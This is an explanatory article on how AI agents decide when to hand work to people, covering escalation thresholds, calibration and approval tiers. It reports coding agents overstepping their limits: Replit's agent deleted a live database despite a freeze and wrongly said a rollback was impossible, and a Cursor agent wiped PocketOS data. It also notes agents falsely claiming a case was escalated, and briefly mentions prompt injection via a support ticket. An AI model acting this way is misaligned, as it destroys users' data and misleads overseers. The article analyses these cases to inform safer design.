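# When AI agents should hand work to people, and how escalation thresholds are set

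## What handing work to a person means

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and help professionals with their work. No agent is right every time, so whoever deploys one has to decide when it acts alone and when it brings in a person. An escalation occurs whenever an agent passes a decision or task to a person.

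In one test from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a full refund of a month's invoice after an outage, but the contract does not entitle them to it. The agent has to look up the contract and reply with the next steps. A correct reply tells the customer that the contract does not cover a full refund. The agent can fail by promising the money or, less obviously, by saying that someone else now has the request when it has no way to pass it to anyone.

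That second failure affects what counts as an "escalation". *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a way of turning written policies into automatic checks, includes a check on whether a support reply connects the customer with a person. A live transfer or a ticket that a human specialist will handle counts, but a phone number or a link to the help pages does not. The check covers only the text of the reply, so a statement that a person will be in touch is enough to pass. The false assurance in the refund case could therefore count as an escalation, even though nobody at the company would hear of the case.

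### Four forms of involvement

Suppose better tools let the agent credit an account, message staff and transfer the chat. A person can then join the refund case in several ways.

The lightest kind of handoff is a clarifying question. For example, the outage may have hit two of the customer's subscriptions when the complaint mentions only one. If the agent asks the customer which one they mean, it collects a fact and keeps the case. If it asks a member of staff, it hands over one small decision, so the question is a minor escalation. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent sends a person a question with set options and a default that applies if no answer arrives in time, then finishes the task itself. With coding agents, the person who gave the task usually answers the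 questions too. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 completed turns in its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the most common reason for the agent to stop was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%).

In an approval request, the agent waits for a person to approve or reject a single action before taking it. For example, it might work out that the contract allows a small credit for the outage, then draft the credit for a member of staff to confirm. Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, a help page for the support agent Fin, describes a setting of this kind called "Ask for input". Fin holds its reply, shows the draft to a member of staff, and answers the customer once that person has responded. If nobody responds, Fin can wait indefinitely, hand over the conversation, or send its latest draft and carry on, depending on which option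 the firm has chosen. Under the last option, staff have a chance to object to the draft, but Fin doesn't need their approval to send it.

A handoff goes further, because the person takes over the whole task or conversation. They become responsible for it immediately but may need time to understand it, so it matters what information they receive with it. Microsoft has its agents send staff the entire conversation, and Intercom's Fin can add a summary of what it tried. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) examined handoffs in products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce and found ways of transferring context, but no test of whether the person receiving it had understood the case.

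Finally, someone who is watching may interrupt, stepping in without the agent having asked. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied support chats on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, where staff supervised an agent and could take over a chat on their own judgment. Since staff could not watch everything, software also flagged chats that looked likely to fail. Wang and colleagues call the staff's own takeovers "human-initiated" escalations, though strictly the agent has not handed anything over. The difference matters to anyone who relies on agents to recognize when they need help. When people interrupted Claude Code, their most frequent reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in at least some of those cases the agent presumably should have asked.

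Products do not use terms such as "escalation" and "approval" consistently. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, for instance, uses "escalation" only for cases the agent hands off because it is uncertain, lacks context or has reached its limits, and treats approval as separate.

These forms can also be grouped more crudely by whether the agent waits for a person. A person is in the loop when the agent pauses for them, as with approval requests, and on the loop when the agent keeps running while they watch and can interrupt it. If the person is away, an agent that has to wait for them stops working, while one that keeps running can make mistakes that nobody catches. Scott Brinker, in the marketing newsletter chiefmartec, adds a position "at the edge", where the agent handles routine cases and sends only the exceptions to people. Most customer support handoffs work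 this way. Brinker also complains, fairly, that the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't show how much judgment the human contributes, since it covers both an intern who spends 15 seconds ticking a box and an expert who spends 45 minutes on a hard decision.

### What sets off an escalation

Five triggers recur in the guidance that vendors give their customers:

- Low confidence. The agent's estimated chance of being right falls below an escalation threshold, the cut-off under which a case goes to a person. Intercom lets firms set this level for "Ask for input", and at the highest setting Fin asks every time.
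- A risky action. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments, and recommends human oversight of such actions until the agent has earned more trust. A firm can also write a fixed rule, such as handing over any conversation about an order above a certain value.
- The customer asks for a person. Fin hands over at once if the request is clear. If the customer only types "agent" or "support", it offers a person and waits for the answer.
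- Repeated failure. OpenAI advises a limit on retries, and Fin treats a customer who repeats the same thing across three turns as stuck.
- Signs of anger. Here Fin may try to solve the problem before it offers a person, because, as Intercom explains, escalating too early makes it less effective.

These triggers can easily conflict. In the refund case the contract is plain, so the agent's confidence is high, and refusing the refund moves no money, so no rule about risky actions applies. But the customer is furious and wants a manager. In *Defining Escalation Criteria That Actually Work in Human-AI Teams*, a practitioner's blog post, Pan would let rising frustration override the confidence score. Someone who counts only correct answers would see no reason to involve staff, because the agent has already got the case right.

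### Two ways of getting it wrong

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that whenever an agent acts, it also decides not to ask. The agent can act or ask, and its own answer can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes, shown here for the refund case.

| | The agent's answer is right | The agent's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent acts alone** | Correct action: it refuses the full refund and cites the contract | Missed escalation: it promises the full refund |
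| **The agent escalates** | Over-escalation: staff repeat a refusal that the agent had ready | Warranted escalation: staff stop the promise before the customer sees it |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju model this choice with no penalty for a correct action. A missed escalation carries a penalty equal to the harm from the error, and every escalation carries a penalty for the person's time, whether or not it was needed. The best threshold depends on the ratio of these two penalties.

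An agent can rarely escalate needlessly and still miss many of the cases it should escalate. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 400 invented healthcare episodes, with four options: answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. The instructions warned that missed escalations do more harm than unnecessary ones, and the scoring counted them five times as heavily. Even so, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the escalations the test required, while escalating fewer than 2% of the cases that did not call for it. Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification, a lighter form of involvement, in 70% of the cases it should have escalated. These were small open models, far weaker than the best agents now on sale, and a single author decided the right answers without a clinician, so the rates should not be generalized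 to other systems. But in any system, a low rate of needless escalation is no evidence of good judgment, since an agent that never escalates has a rate of zero.

A confidence threshold also assumes that the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated agent states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. An overconfident agent acts on cases it should have handed to staff, and an underconfident one hands over cases it would have got right. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested stated an average confidence between 83% and 95%, which barely differed between their right and wrong decisions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's escalation rate that it estimated its own accuracy at about 80% on average, close to the true 78%. But the average was close only because opposite errors cancelled out. The model underestimated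 its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loan approvals and overestimated it by as much as 27 on spotting toxic comments.

The table also assumes that the person gets the case right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju build this in by using the human's own preference as the standard of correctness. Real reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and approval fatigue, a decline in attention after answering many requests that are nearly all harmless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore models a reviewer whose reliability falls as escalations pile up. On that model, over-escalation adds to the wage bill and also uses up attention that a dangerous case will need later. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* accordingly recommends that firms pause agents only for high-risk decisions. Another response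 is an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. The one in the coding tool Cursor blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer route without asking the user.

### Why firms notice one error more than the other

Pan observes that over-escalation lengthens handling time and raises the cost of each contact, so it shows up in the accounts. The employee who receives a needless handoff can also report it, and Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it* recommends that staff flag whether each handoff needed a person.

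Staff can't do the same for a missed escalation, because they never saw it. Often only the customer did, and the customer may not yet know that anything went wrong. If the agent wrongly promises a refund, the customer leaves the chat content and finds out when the money fails to arrive. Customers who do know often keep quiet. In Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025), a survey of more than 20,000 consumers, 29% told the company directly after a bad experience and 30% told no one. The question covered bad experiences of every kind, not only those with AI. Most chats also go unrated; in the Alibaba study, customers rated only 17%. Repeat contacts are a better sign of missed escalations, and 43% of those chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, but that figure includes chats that staff handled from start to finish.

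The way firms review their agents can widen the blind spot. Microsoft's *Topic escalation analysis* aims to reduce escalations. It advises firms to pick the topics that produce the most, filter the transcripts for conversations that ended with a person, and read about ten. In its worked example, seven of ten customers who escalated while checking an order were really asking about a missing package, so the remedy is to teach the agent about missing packages. That is sensible, but the sample excludes customers with missing packages who gave up and closed the window.

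The containment rate, the main metric in this business, has the same defect. It is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a member of staff, whether or not the agent solved the problem. If 100 people contact a firm and 80 never reach staff, containment is 80%, even if 20 of those 80 left with a wrong answer. Decagon's *Chatbot containment rate*, a vendor's glossary entry, first describes contained contacts as "fully resolved" but then includes any session that "ends without a transfer request", which is a much weaker condition. A technical book from Manning explains more carefully that some contained calls fail and some transferred calls are not failures.

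Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* criticises containment on these grounds and instead recommends the resolution rate, which is meant to measure whether the customer's problem was solved. But Intercom, which sells Fin and charges by the resolution, also counts an "assumed resolution" when the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. The wrongly promised refund would count as one. According to a post on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), the company deducts a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation. The post also asks whether anyone tracks customers who return through a different channel.

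There are four main views on how to decide when an agent should involve a person. The first is to weigh the harm from a likely mistake against the time a person would spend. The second is to require approval for certain kinds of action, however confident the agent is. The third is to give customers a person when they ask for one. The fourth is to leave routine review to software while people watch and step in when needed. Supporters of these views disagree about whether anyone can set a good threshold in practice, whether escalation makes customers more satisfied, whether human reviewers catch harmful or wrong actions, and whether less human involvement weakens oversight.

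## Escalating when a likely mistake costs more than a person's time

On the first of the four views, a firm should escalate a case to a member of staff only where this will probably prevent a mistake that costs more than that person's time. Suppose a support agent has worked out that the firm owes a customer a $40 credit. Having someone check this costs $4 in wages, and if the agent is wrong the firm loses the $40. Whether the agent should ask then depends on how likely it is to be right.

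### Deriving the threshold

This reasoning predates language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. A system that rejects more cases makes fewer errors, and Chow derived the rule that gives the best trade-off between the two. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) restate this rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If rejecting a case carries a fixed penalty c and an error carries a penalty of 1, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c.

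DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju carry this over to agents, with a separate price for each side. Write p for the agent's chance of being right, c_l for the cost of the person's labour and c_w for the cost of a wrong action. Acting alone costs (1 − p)c_w on average. Escalating costs c_l, if we assume for now that the person always gets the case right. So escalating is cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p)c_w

Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives the escalation threshold. The agent should escalate when

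p < 1 − c_l/c_w

For the credit, the threshold is 1 − 4/40, or 0.90. If the agent is 95% likely to be right, acting costs $2 on average, less than the $4 review, so it should act. At 85%, acting costs $6 on average, so it should ask. At 90%, acting and asking cost the same. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that for a well-calibrated agent, this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost.

If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75, and if it costs a hundred times as much, 0.99. Review can also be too expensive to be worthwhile. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of software that decides which content-moderation cases to send to people, used reviewers' time and hourly pay to calculate that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.36. A well-calibrated model would never escalate a yes-or-no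 decision at that threshold, because the likelier of two answers always has at least a 0.5 chance of being right.

Different mistakes in the same job can need different thresholds. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They assumed a penalty of 100 for missing a dangerous day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert's review. If the expert is always right, a prediction of "safe" should go to the expert when its chance of being correct is below 99%, and a prediction of "dangerous" when its chance is below about 67%. A support agent would also need different thresholds if wrongly refusing a credit loses a customer and wrongly granting one loses $40.

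Yu and colleagues also compared policies on 1,208 days of river data. Reviewing every day would have cost 1 unit a day, even if the reviewers made no mistakes. The program acting alone, with its cut-off adjusted for the unequal costs, cost 0.596 units a day. Chow's confidence rule sent 31% of days to review and cost 0.416. The prices were illustrative and the program was a simple classifier, but the result matches the theory's prediction that some review, in the right places, costs less than either no review or a great deal of it.

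### Why supporters think a price is unavoidable

The best argument for weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of a review is that every firm with a threshold already does so, whether it means to or not. A manager who picks a threshold of 0.80 because it sounds about right is acting as though a mistake costs five times as much as a review. A firm that leaves the threshold to the model accepts a cost ratio that nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and looked for the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. These thresholds imply that the first model behaves as if a mistake costs about twice as much as a review, and the second as if it costs eleven times as much, though both come from the same company. If a firm writes down its own estimates of these costs, people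 can at least debate them.

Stating the costs separately also makes the policy easier to change. Shaikh (2026) points out in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* that the estimate of an agent's accuracy doesn't depend on what mistakes cost. If wages rise or a product becomes riskier, the firm can recalculate the threshold without collecting new data or retraining anything. A system trained directly to choose between acting and asking would have to be retrained for the new costs.

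The cost of review can vary by the minute, because each case escalated when staff are busy also delays the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy is still a threshold, with the expected cost of that delay added to the cost of the review.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Chow's rule determines when a system should decline to answer, but not who handles the case afterwards. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) included that person's accuracy in the decision and called the result "learning to defer". In their example, a model that looks for skin cancer is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment. Chow's reasoning would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They prove that the older approach is a special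 case of theirs, in which the person does equally well on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag give the resulting rule when accuracy is all that counts: defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They add that one can include a charge for the expert's time. Putting that charge together with the two costs from before gives a more realistic threshold. Let h be the reviewer's chance of being right, and suppose a reviewer's mistake costs as much as the agent's. Escalating now costs c_l for the review plus (1 − h)c_w for the risk that the reviewer gets it wrong. The agent should escalate when

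c_l + (1 − h)c_w < (1 − p)c_w

which simplifies to

p < h − c_l/c_w

If staff get 95% of credits right, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. When the agent is 88% likely to be right, acting costs $4.80 on average. Escalating costs more, at $6, which is $4 for the review plus $2 for the 5% chance that staff make a $40 mistake. The first formula includes only the $4, so under it the firm would escalate this case.

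A worse reviewer means fewer escalations, because the firm is paying for the difference between h and p, and a worse reviewer makes that difference smaller. With staff who are right 80% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.70.

| Cost of a mistake, in reviews | Threshold with a perfect reviewer | Threshold with a reviewer who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
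| 100 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Human review can make a system less accurate even when the reviewer's time costs nothing. Yu and colleagues show that sending a set of cases to a person raises overall accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases. In their river test, the predicted break-even was a reviewer accuracy of about 93%, and the measured one was between 90% and 95%. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time would therefore have made that system less accurate.

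The formula fits a handoff but not an approval request, where a wrong action goes through only if the agent errs and the reviewer fails to notice. If reviewers catch a share d of wrong actions and never block a right one, review saves d(1 − p)c_w on average, and the agent should ask when p < 1 − c_l/(d × c_w). With d at 0.80, the threshold for the credit is 0.875, compared with 0.70 for a handoff to someone who is right 80% of the time. A mediocre reviewer is therefore more useful than a mediocre replacement, provided the reviewer actually checks the agent's actions.

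h also varies from case to case, as the melanoma example shows. Staff may handle contract questions very well and technical faults poorly, and they may have information about a customer that the agent lacks. Mozannar and Sontag argue for training the model and the deferral rule together, so that a model's limited capacity goes mainly to the cases the expert handles badly. A firm that can't retrain the agent it has bought can still set a different threshold for each kind of case.

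### What overconfidence costs

These calculations use the agent's true chance of being right, but the agent only has an estimate. Suppose its estimates are always 10 percentage points too high, and the reviewer is again perfect, so the threshold is 90%. The agent then acts whenever its true chance of being right is at least 80%. If that chance is 85%, the agent estimates 95% and acts, which costs $6 on average. A perfect review would have cost $4.

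The opposite error wastes money too. An agent whose estimates are 10 percentage points too low reaches 90% only when it is certain to be right, so it escalates every other case. When it is 95% likely to be right, the firm spends $4 to avoid an average loss of $2. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

According to Shaikh, at the threshold where acting and escalating cost the same, the average loss from bad estimates is at most the cost of a mistake multiplied by the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. For the credit, that is $40 × 0.10, or $4 a case. Shaikh concludes that a firm gains more from improving the estimates than from refining the decision rule. That seems to me a fair reading of the bound, though it matters what kind of error the estimates contain.

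The firm can fix a constant bias by subtracting 0.10 from every estimate, but errors that differ from case to case are harder to fix. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case.

The worst failures are those that look like successes. Shaikh simulated an agent and increased the share of its failures that gave the same signals as its successes. As that share rose from zero to 30%, the agent's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Its escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so anyone judging it by that rate would have thought it was doing better.

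Acting alone can also prevent the firm from correcting a bad estimate of the agent's accuracy. Staff judge only the cases they review, so if the firm overrates the agent on some type of case, the agent stops escalating that type and nobody finds out. Saketos and colleagues address this by starting with a deliberately low estimate of the agent's accuracy. The agent escalates more at first, then takes over each type of case once reviews show it can be trusted.

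### Tasks with many steps

Issuing a credit is a single decision, but an agent that investigates a billing dispute or fixes a bug may take dozens of steps and could ask for help at any of them. Designers of automated phone lines faced this problem early. Paek and Horvitz (2004), in *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models*, observed that such systems often relied on ad-hoc rules for passing callers to an operator, and proposed comparing costs and benefits instead.

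In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) worked out when VoiceDialer should transfer a caller to a receptionist. VoiceDialer was a Microsoft system that listened for an employee's name and connected the call. It kept trying for up to four steps or until it had made a set number of mistakes. In logs of about 60,000 calls, it connected 45% of callers itself, while 25% asked for an operator and 13% hung up. Horvitz and Paek trained models to predict, at each step, how the call would end and how long it would take. Their policy transferred the caller as soon as continuing with VoiceDialer was likely to take longer than waiting for a receptionist. They tested the policy by replaying logged calls. When they assumed no wait for a receptionist, it transferred every caller who had asked for an operator, and did so before the caller asked. As the assumed wait grew, it transferred fewer.

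Shaikh gives a formula for the same kind of choice. Let p now stand for the agent's current estimate that its finished work will be right, n for the number of steps left and k for the cost of each step. Finishing alone costs nk for the remaining work plus (1 − p)c_w for the risk of a wrong result. Escalating costs c_l + (1 − h)c_w, as before. In this notation, the agent should escalate when

p < h − c_l/c_w + nk/c_w

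The first term, h, is the chance that whoever takes over gets it right. The higher it is, the sooner the agent should ask. The second is the cost of escalating as a share of the cost of a mistake, and it makes the agent slower to ask. The third is the cost of the remaining work if the agent carries on. It raises the threshold early in a task, when most of that work can still be avoided, and drops to zero at the end. With the earlier figures and 20 steps left at 10 cents each, the threshold is 0.90. By the last step it falls to 0.85, the same as for a single decision with a fallible reviewer.

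Shaikh acknowledges that this formula is flawed because it compares asking now with never asking, and leaves out the option of working a little longer before deciding. A few more steps may show that the task is going well or that it is hopeless. The full solution works backwards from the last step, calculating the value of waiting at each one. In Shaikh's simulation, the simple formula set the first threshold at 0.83, while the agent's starting chance of success was 0.60. With this formula, the agent escalated 62% of tasks on the first step and 68% overall, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. With the full solution, it escalated 40% of tasks, 96.0% of the final answers were right, and the total cost was lower. An agent should therefore usually look into a problem before asking for help if each step is cheap. If steps are expensive, the best policy can be to ask at once.

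In Shaikh's work the agent hands over to a stronger model. Handing over to a person changes the numbers, because a person's time costs far more than a few seconds of computing. Shaikh also tested a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks, using a small coding model that could pass work to a larger one. It raised accuracy from 62% to about 75% and generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model would have alone, because abandoning bad attempts early saved more tokens than the larger model used. Savings on computing will rarely cover the cost of an engineer's time. When the agent hands over to a person, the third term matters mainly if the remaining steps use up something valuable, such as the customer's patience.

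Escalating may also take more of a person's time as the task goes on, since someone who takes over late has more to read. Shaikh treats h as fixed, but hard tasks tend to be hard for everyone. Of the 97 programming tasks that the small model failed, the larger one also failed 43. Staff will presumably find some of an agent's failures difficult too, so a firm that measures their accuracy on ordinary cases will overestimate it on escalated ones.

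The structure of the choice carries over to people. The agent should keep updating its estimate and weigh the likely benefit of help against the time it would take a person. But the formula covers only handoffs, after which the agent does no more work, and it counts only mistakes in the final result. An agent with tools can do damage partway through a task, for instance by deleting a file. Such a step needs its own decision about whether to ask, or a fixed rule requiring approval.

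### Objections of principle

Many mistakes have no obvious price. A firm can work out the cost of ten minutes of a nurse's time more easily than the harm of giving a patient misleading advice. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) accept that the cost of review is hard to state when errors are measured in different units, and they describe two ways around this. A firm can set the highest error rate it will accept among the cases the system handles alone, then have the system handle as many as it can within that limit. Alternatively, it can set the share of cases the system must handle and minimize the errors among them. They prove that both methods lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a cut-off on the risk of each case.

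A hospital could decide that at most 2% of the answers its agent gives alone may be wrong, without putting a price on a nurse's time. The agent would take the safest cases first and stop when their average chance of error reached 2%. This addresses the practical difficulty of setting a price, but the limit still implies a trade-off between mistakes and reviews. If the cut-off lands at 92% confidence, the hospital is treating a mistake as 12.5 times as bad as a review. The limit also doesn't help much when some mistakes are far worse than others, because the hospital must still weigh them against each other.

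Supporters can also answer that a rough price is often enough. If a mistake on the credit costs $80 instead of $40, the right threshold is 0.95 instead of 0.90. A firm that uses 0.90 makes the wrong choice only on cases between the two thresholds, and loses at most $4 on average per case.

That answer fails for rare disasters. Suppose a review costs $4 and a wrong command could destroy data worth $4 million. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold is 0.999999. To tell whether an agent fails once in a million times or once in a hundred thousand, a firm would need an enormous number of past cases, which it won't have. Yu and colleagues had difficulty even at a risk of 1%. They trained a model on 1,195 days of data to estimate the chance of error from several signals. It ranked predictions by their likelihood of error better than plain confidence did, but it sent more days to review (44% against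 31%) and cost more (0.567 a day against 0.416).

Someone who favours weighing costs can reply that an agent should ask every time if it can't show that its risk is below one in a million. Yu and colleagues include such a fallback. When a case looks unlike the training data, they treat the risk of error as at least one half, which in their setting sends the case to a person if the reviewer is perfect. At ten other river stations, the fallback flagged every day. It had the lowest cost of any policy at eight of them, but only on the assumption that reviewers were perfect and available without limit.

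The reply is sound, but it makes the agent's confidence irrelevant for the most dangerous actions, so the firm ends up with much the same policy as one that requires approval for certain kinds of action. Expected cost also treats a million reviews at $4 each as equal to one loss of $4 million. A small firm might be able to pay for the reviews over years but not survive the single loss. The firm can allow for this by counting a ruinous loss as worse than its dollar value, but someone then has to judge how much worse.

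The last objection is that whoever pays for the review may not bear the full cost of a mistake. In the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use, the same person bears both costs. In customer service, the firm pays for the review, while much of the harm from a mistake may fall on the customer. Suppose a review costs $4 and a mistake costs $40, of which the firm bears only $10. A firm that counts only its own losses will set the threshold at 0.60 instead of 0.90. When the agent is 70% likely to be right, the firm will skip the review and save $4, but the average loss from mistakes will be $12, of which the firm bears $3.

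One answer is to include everyone's losses in c_w. Horvitz and Paek sketch how a firm might do this for phone calls. They put a price on the caller's time in the queue and on the frustration of dealing with a machine that keeps mishearing, and suggest asking callers what they would pay to avoid it. They also count the cost of losing callers who hang up. But they let the organisation that runs the phone line choose what to count, and a lost caller matters in their model because the organisation loses something. Where customers can't easily leave, or never learn of the mistake, a firm has little reason to count their losses unless a law or a contract makes it pay for them.

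Adding up everyone's losses can still hide who suffers them. Madras and colleagues consider a doctor whose decisions are biased against one group of patients. A less biased model should defer to the doctor less often on that group's cases, even when it is unsure. So they add a training penalty for differences in error rates between groups, and someone has to decide how large it should be.

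## Requiring approval for certain kinds of action

Weighing costs works only if a firm can estimate how likely the agent is to be wrong. On the second view, the firm should decide in advance which kinds of action need a person's approval, and the agent must ask every time, however unlikely an error seems. For example, a support agent might issue credits of up to $50 on its own but need a staff member to approve anything larger.

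### Why confidence should not decide

Supporters of requiring approval for certain kinds of action argue that agents judge their own work badly. The healthcare models that Zheng and colleagues tested were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Atlassian warns users of its project-management tool Jira not to rely on an agent to judge its own confidence, and recommends triggers that a firm can define itself, such as a change above a set size. A tutorial on the programming site freeCodeCamp describes two problems that accurate confidence estimates would not fix. A customer can plant a sentence in a support ticket that gets the model to treat a fraud report as a routine question, and the same ticket may get a different decision after the provider updates the model.

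Second, some losses are permanent. A firm that notices a mistaken credit can usually reverse it, but it can't recall private data that a stranger has already read. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when a harm is irreversible and larger than a firm is willing to bear, controls that detect or reverse mistakes are not enough, and the firm has to prevent the action. It can withhold permission from the agent, or send the action down a separate path with its own authorisation and no agent involved.

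Finally, someone must be accountable for the decision. In Jira, a release or a change to a live system can wait until a named person approves or declines it, and the software records who decided and when. A manager can then ask that person for their reasons, which a confidence score of 93% doesn't provide. This argument would hold even if the agent were more accurate than the approver, but it assumes that the approver had enough time and information to decide properly and wasn't just there to take the blame.

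Vendors disagree about how long approval rules should last. OpenAI's rule for high-risk actions applies only until the agent has earned trust. Atlassian says human checkpoints are not "a temporary crutch", but it also advises firms to give agents more freedom as they earn trust.

### The Replit deletion

Supporters of approval requirements often cite an incident from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and it had direct access to live data because development and production shared a database.

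Lemkin already had a rule against changes without human approval, but nothing outside the model enforced it. A database permission that let the agent read live data but not change it would have stopped the deletion. An enforced approval request would have paused it, and Lemkin would surely have refused, since he had forbidden all changes. A confidence threshold would have helped only if the agent had reported low confidence in the command, and it had already disregarded much plainer signals.

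The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. This mistake is a good reason not to let an agent decide how reversible its own actions are.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read the production database but can't change it. The agent's work can still alter that database indirectly. When a user publishes an application, Replit copies any structural changes the agent made in the development database, including deleted tables and columns, to the production database. A person can edit production data by hand and presumably chooses when to publish, but may not realise that publishing will also delete a column.

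A similar accident in April 2026 shows that the missing approval rule may be another company's to set. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes how an agent in Cursor deleted the live data of a startup called PocketOS with one call to its cloud host, Railway. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the call also deleted the backups because they were on the same volume. The agent had been working in a test environment, but its access token also worked on the live one. PocketOS's founder blamed these arrangements more than the model. A token with narrower access would have contained the mistake without requiring anyone's approval.

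### Sorting actions into tiers

A firm that wants such rules must first sort its agent's actions by risk. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The financial-stability analysis also considers how far damage could spread and how many steps the agent takes between human checks, since each step is another chance to do harm. An agent that makes external payments with little review therefore belongs in a stricter tier than one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

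*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a more detailed scale based on reversibility alone. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Looking up an order | Act alone |
| Restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has acted on or seen changed | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
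| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Making a booking that the firm can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending customer data to an outsider | Never act alone |

An action with several effects is classified by its worst effect, and any action the scale doesn't cover counts as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools and classified 62% as having no effect and 21% as irreversible.

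A reversible mistake can still do serious harm. A payment that the firm can claw back next month may leave a customer unable to pay rent, so the firm also needs limits on money and reach.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle tier between acting without notice and waiting for approval, in which the user sees a notification and has a short window, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel the action. This works only if the user is at the screen.

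*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that software first check the rules that forbid actions, then the rules that allow them, and send any action that no rule covers to a person. In this order, a ban overrides any permission, and an action that nobody foresaw goes to a person by default.

### Rules for transferring customers

Customer service agents need rules about requests as well as actions. τ-bench, which tests agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop, includes a written policy for each business. Under both policies, the agent should transfer a customer to a person only if the request is beyond what the agent can do. Before changing a booking or an order, the agent must describe the change and get an explicit yes from the customer. Neither rule mentions the agent's confidence, and routine approval comes from the customer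 rather than staff.

The agent should refuse requests that are against the policy. If a customer demands a change to a basic economy ticket, which the airline doesn't allow, the agent refuses instead of transferring the customer to staff. Under the same rule, the agent wouldn't transfer the refund dispute over the outage either.

Even explicit policies are easy to misapply, so a firm should expect its staff to misread its own. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of flaws in the grading or the task description. Some of the official answers contradicted the airline policy, for instance by cancelling flights that the agent was not allowed to cancel.

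### Enforcing a rule outside the model

The Replit case shows why supporters want rules in ordinary code. The freeCodeCamp tutorial describes an agent that sorted support tickets for Visa, Anthropic's Claude and the hiring platform HackerRank. A short function that doesn't use a language model decides what happens to each ticket. It sends the ticket to a person if it carries a warning such as "stolen card", if it looks like an attempt to manipulate the model, or if the search finds no relevant documentation. Harmless questions on other subjects get a standard refusal. The model may draft answers only to the remaining tickets. The same inputs always produce the same decision, and the author could test every branch.

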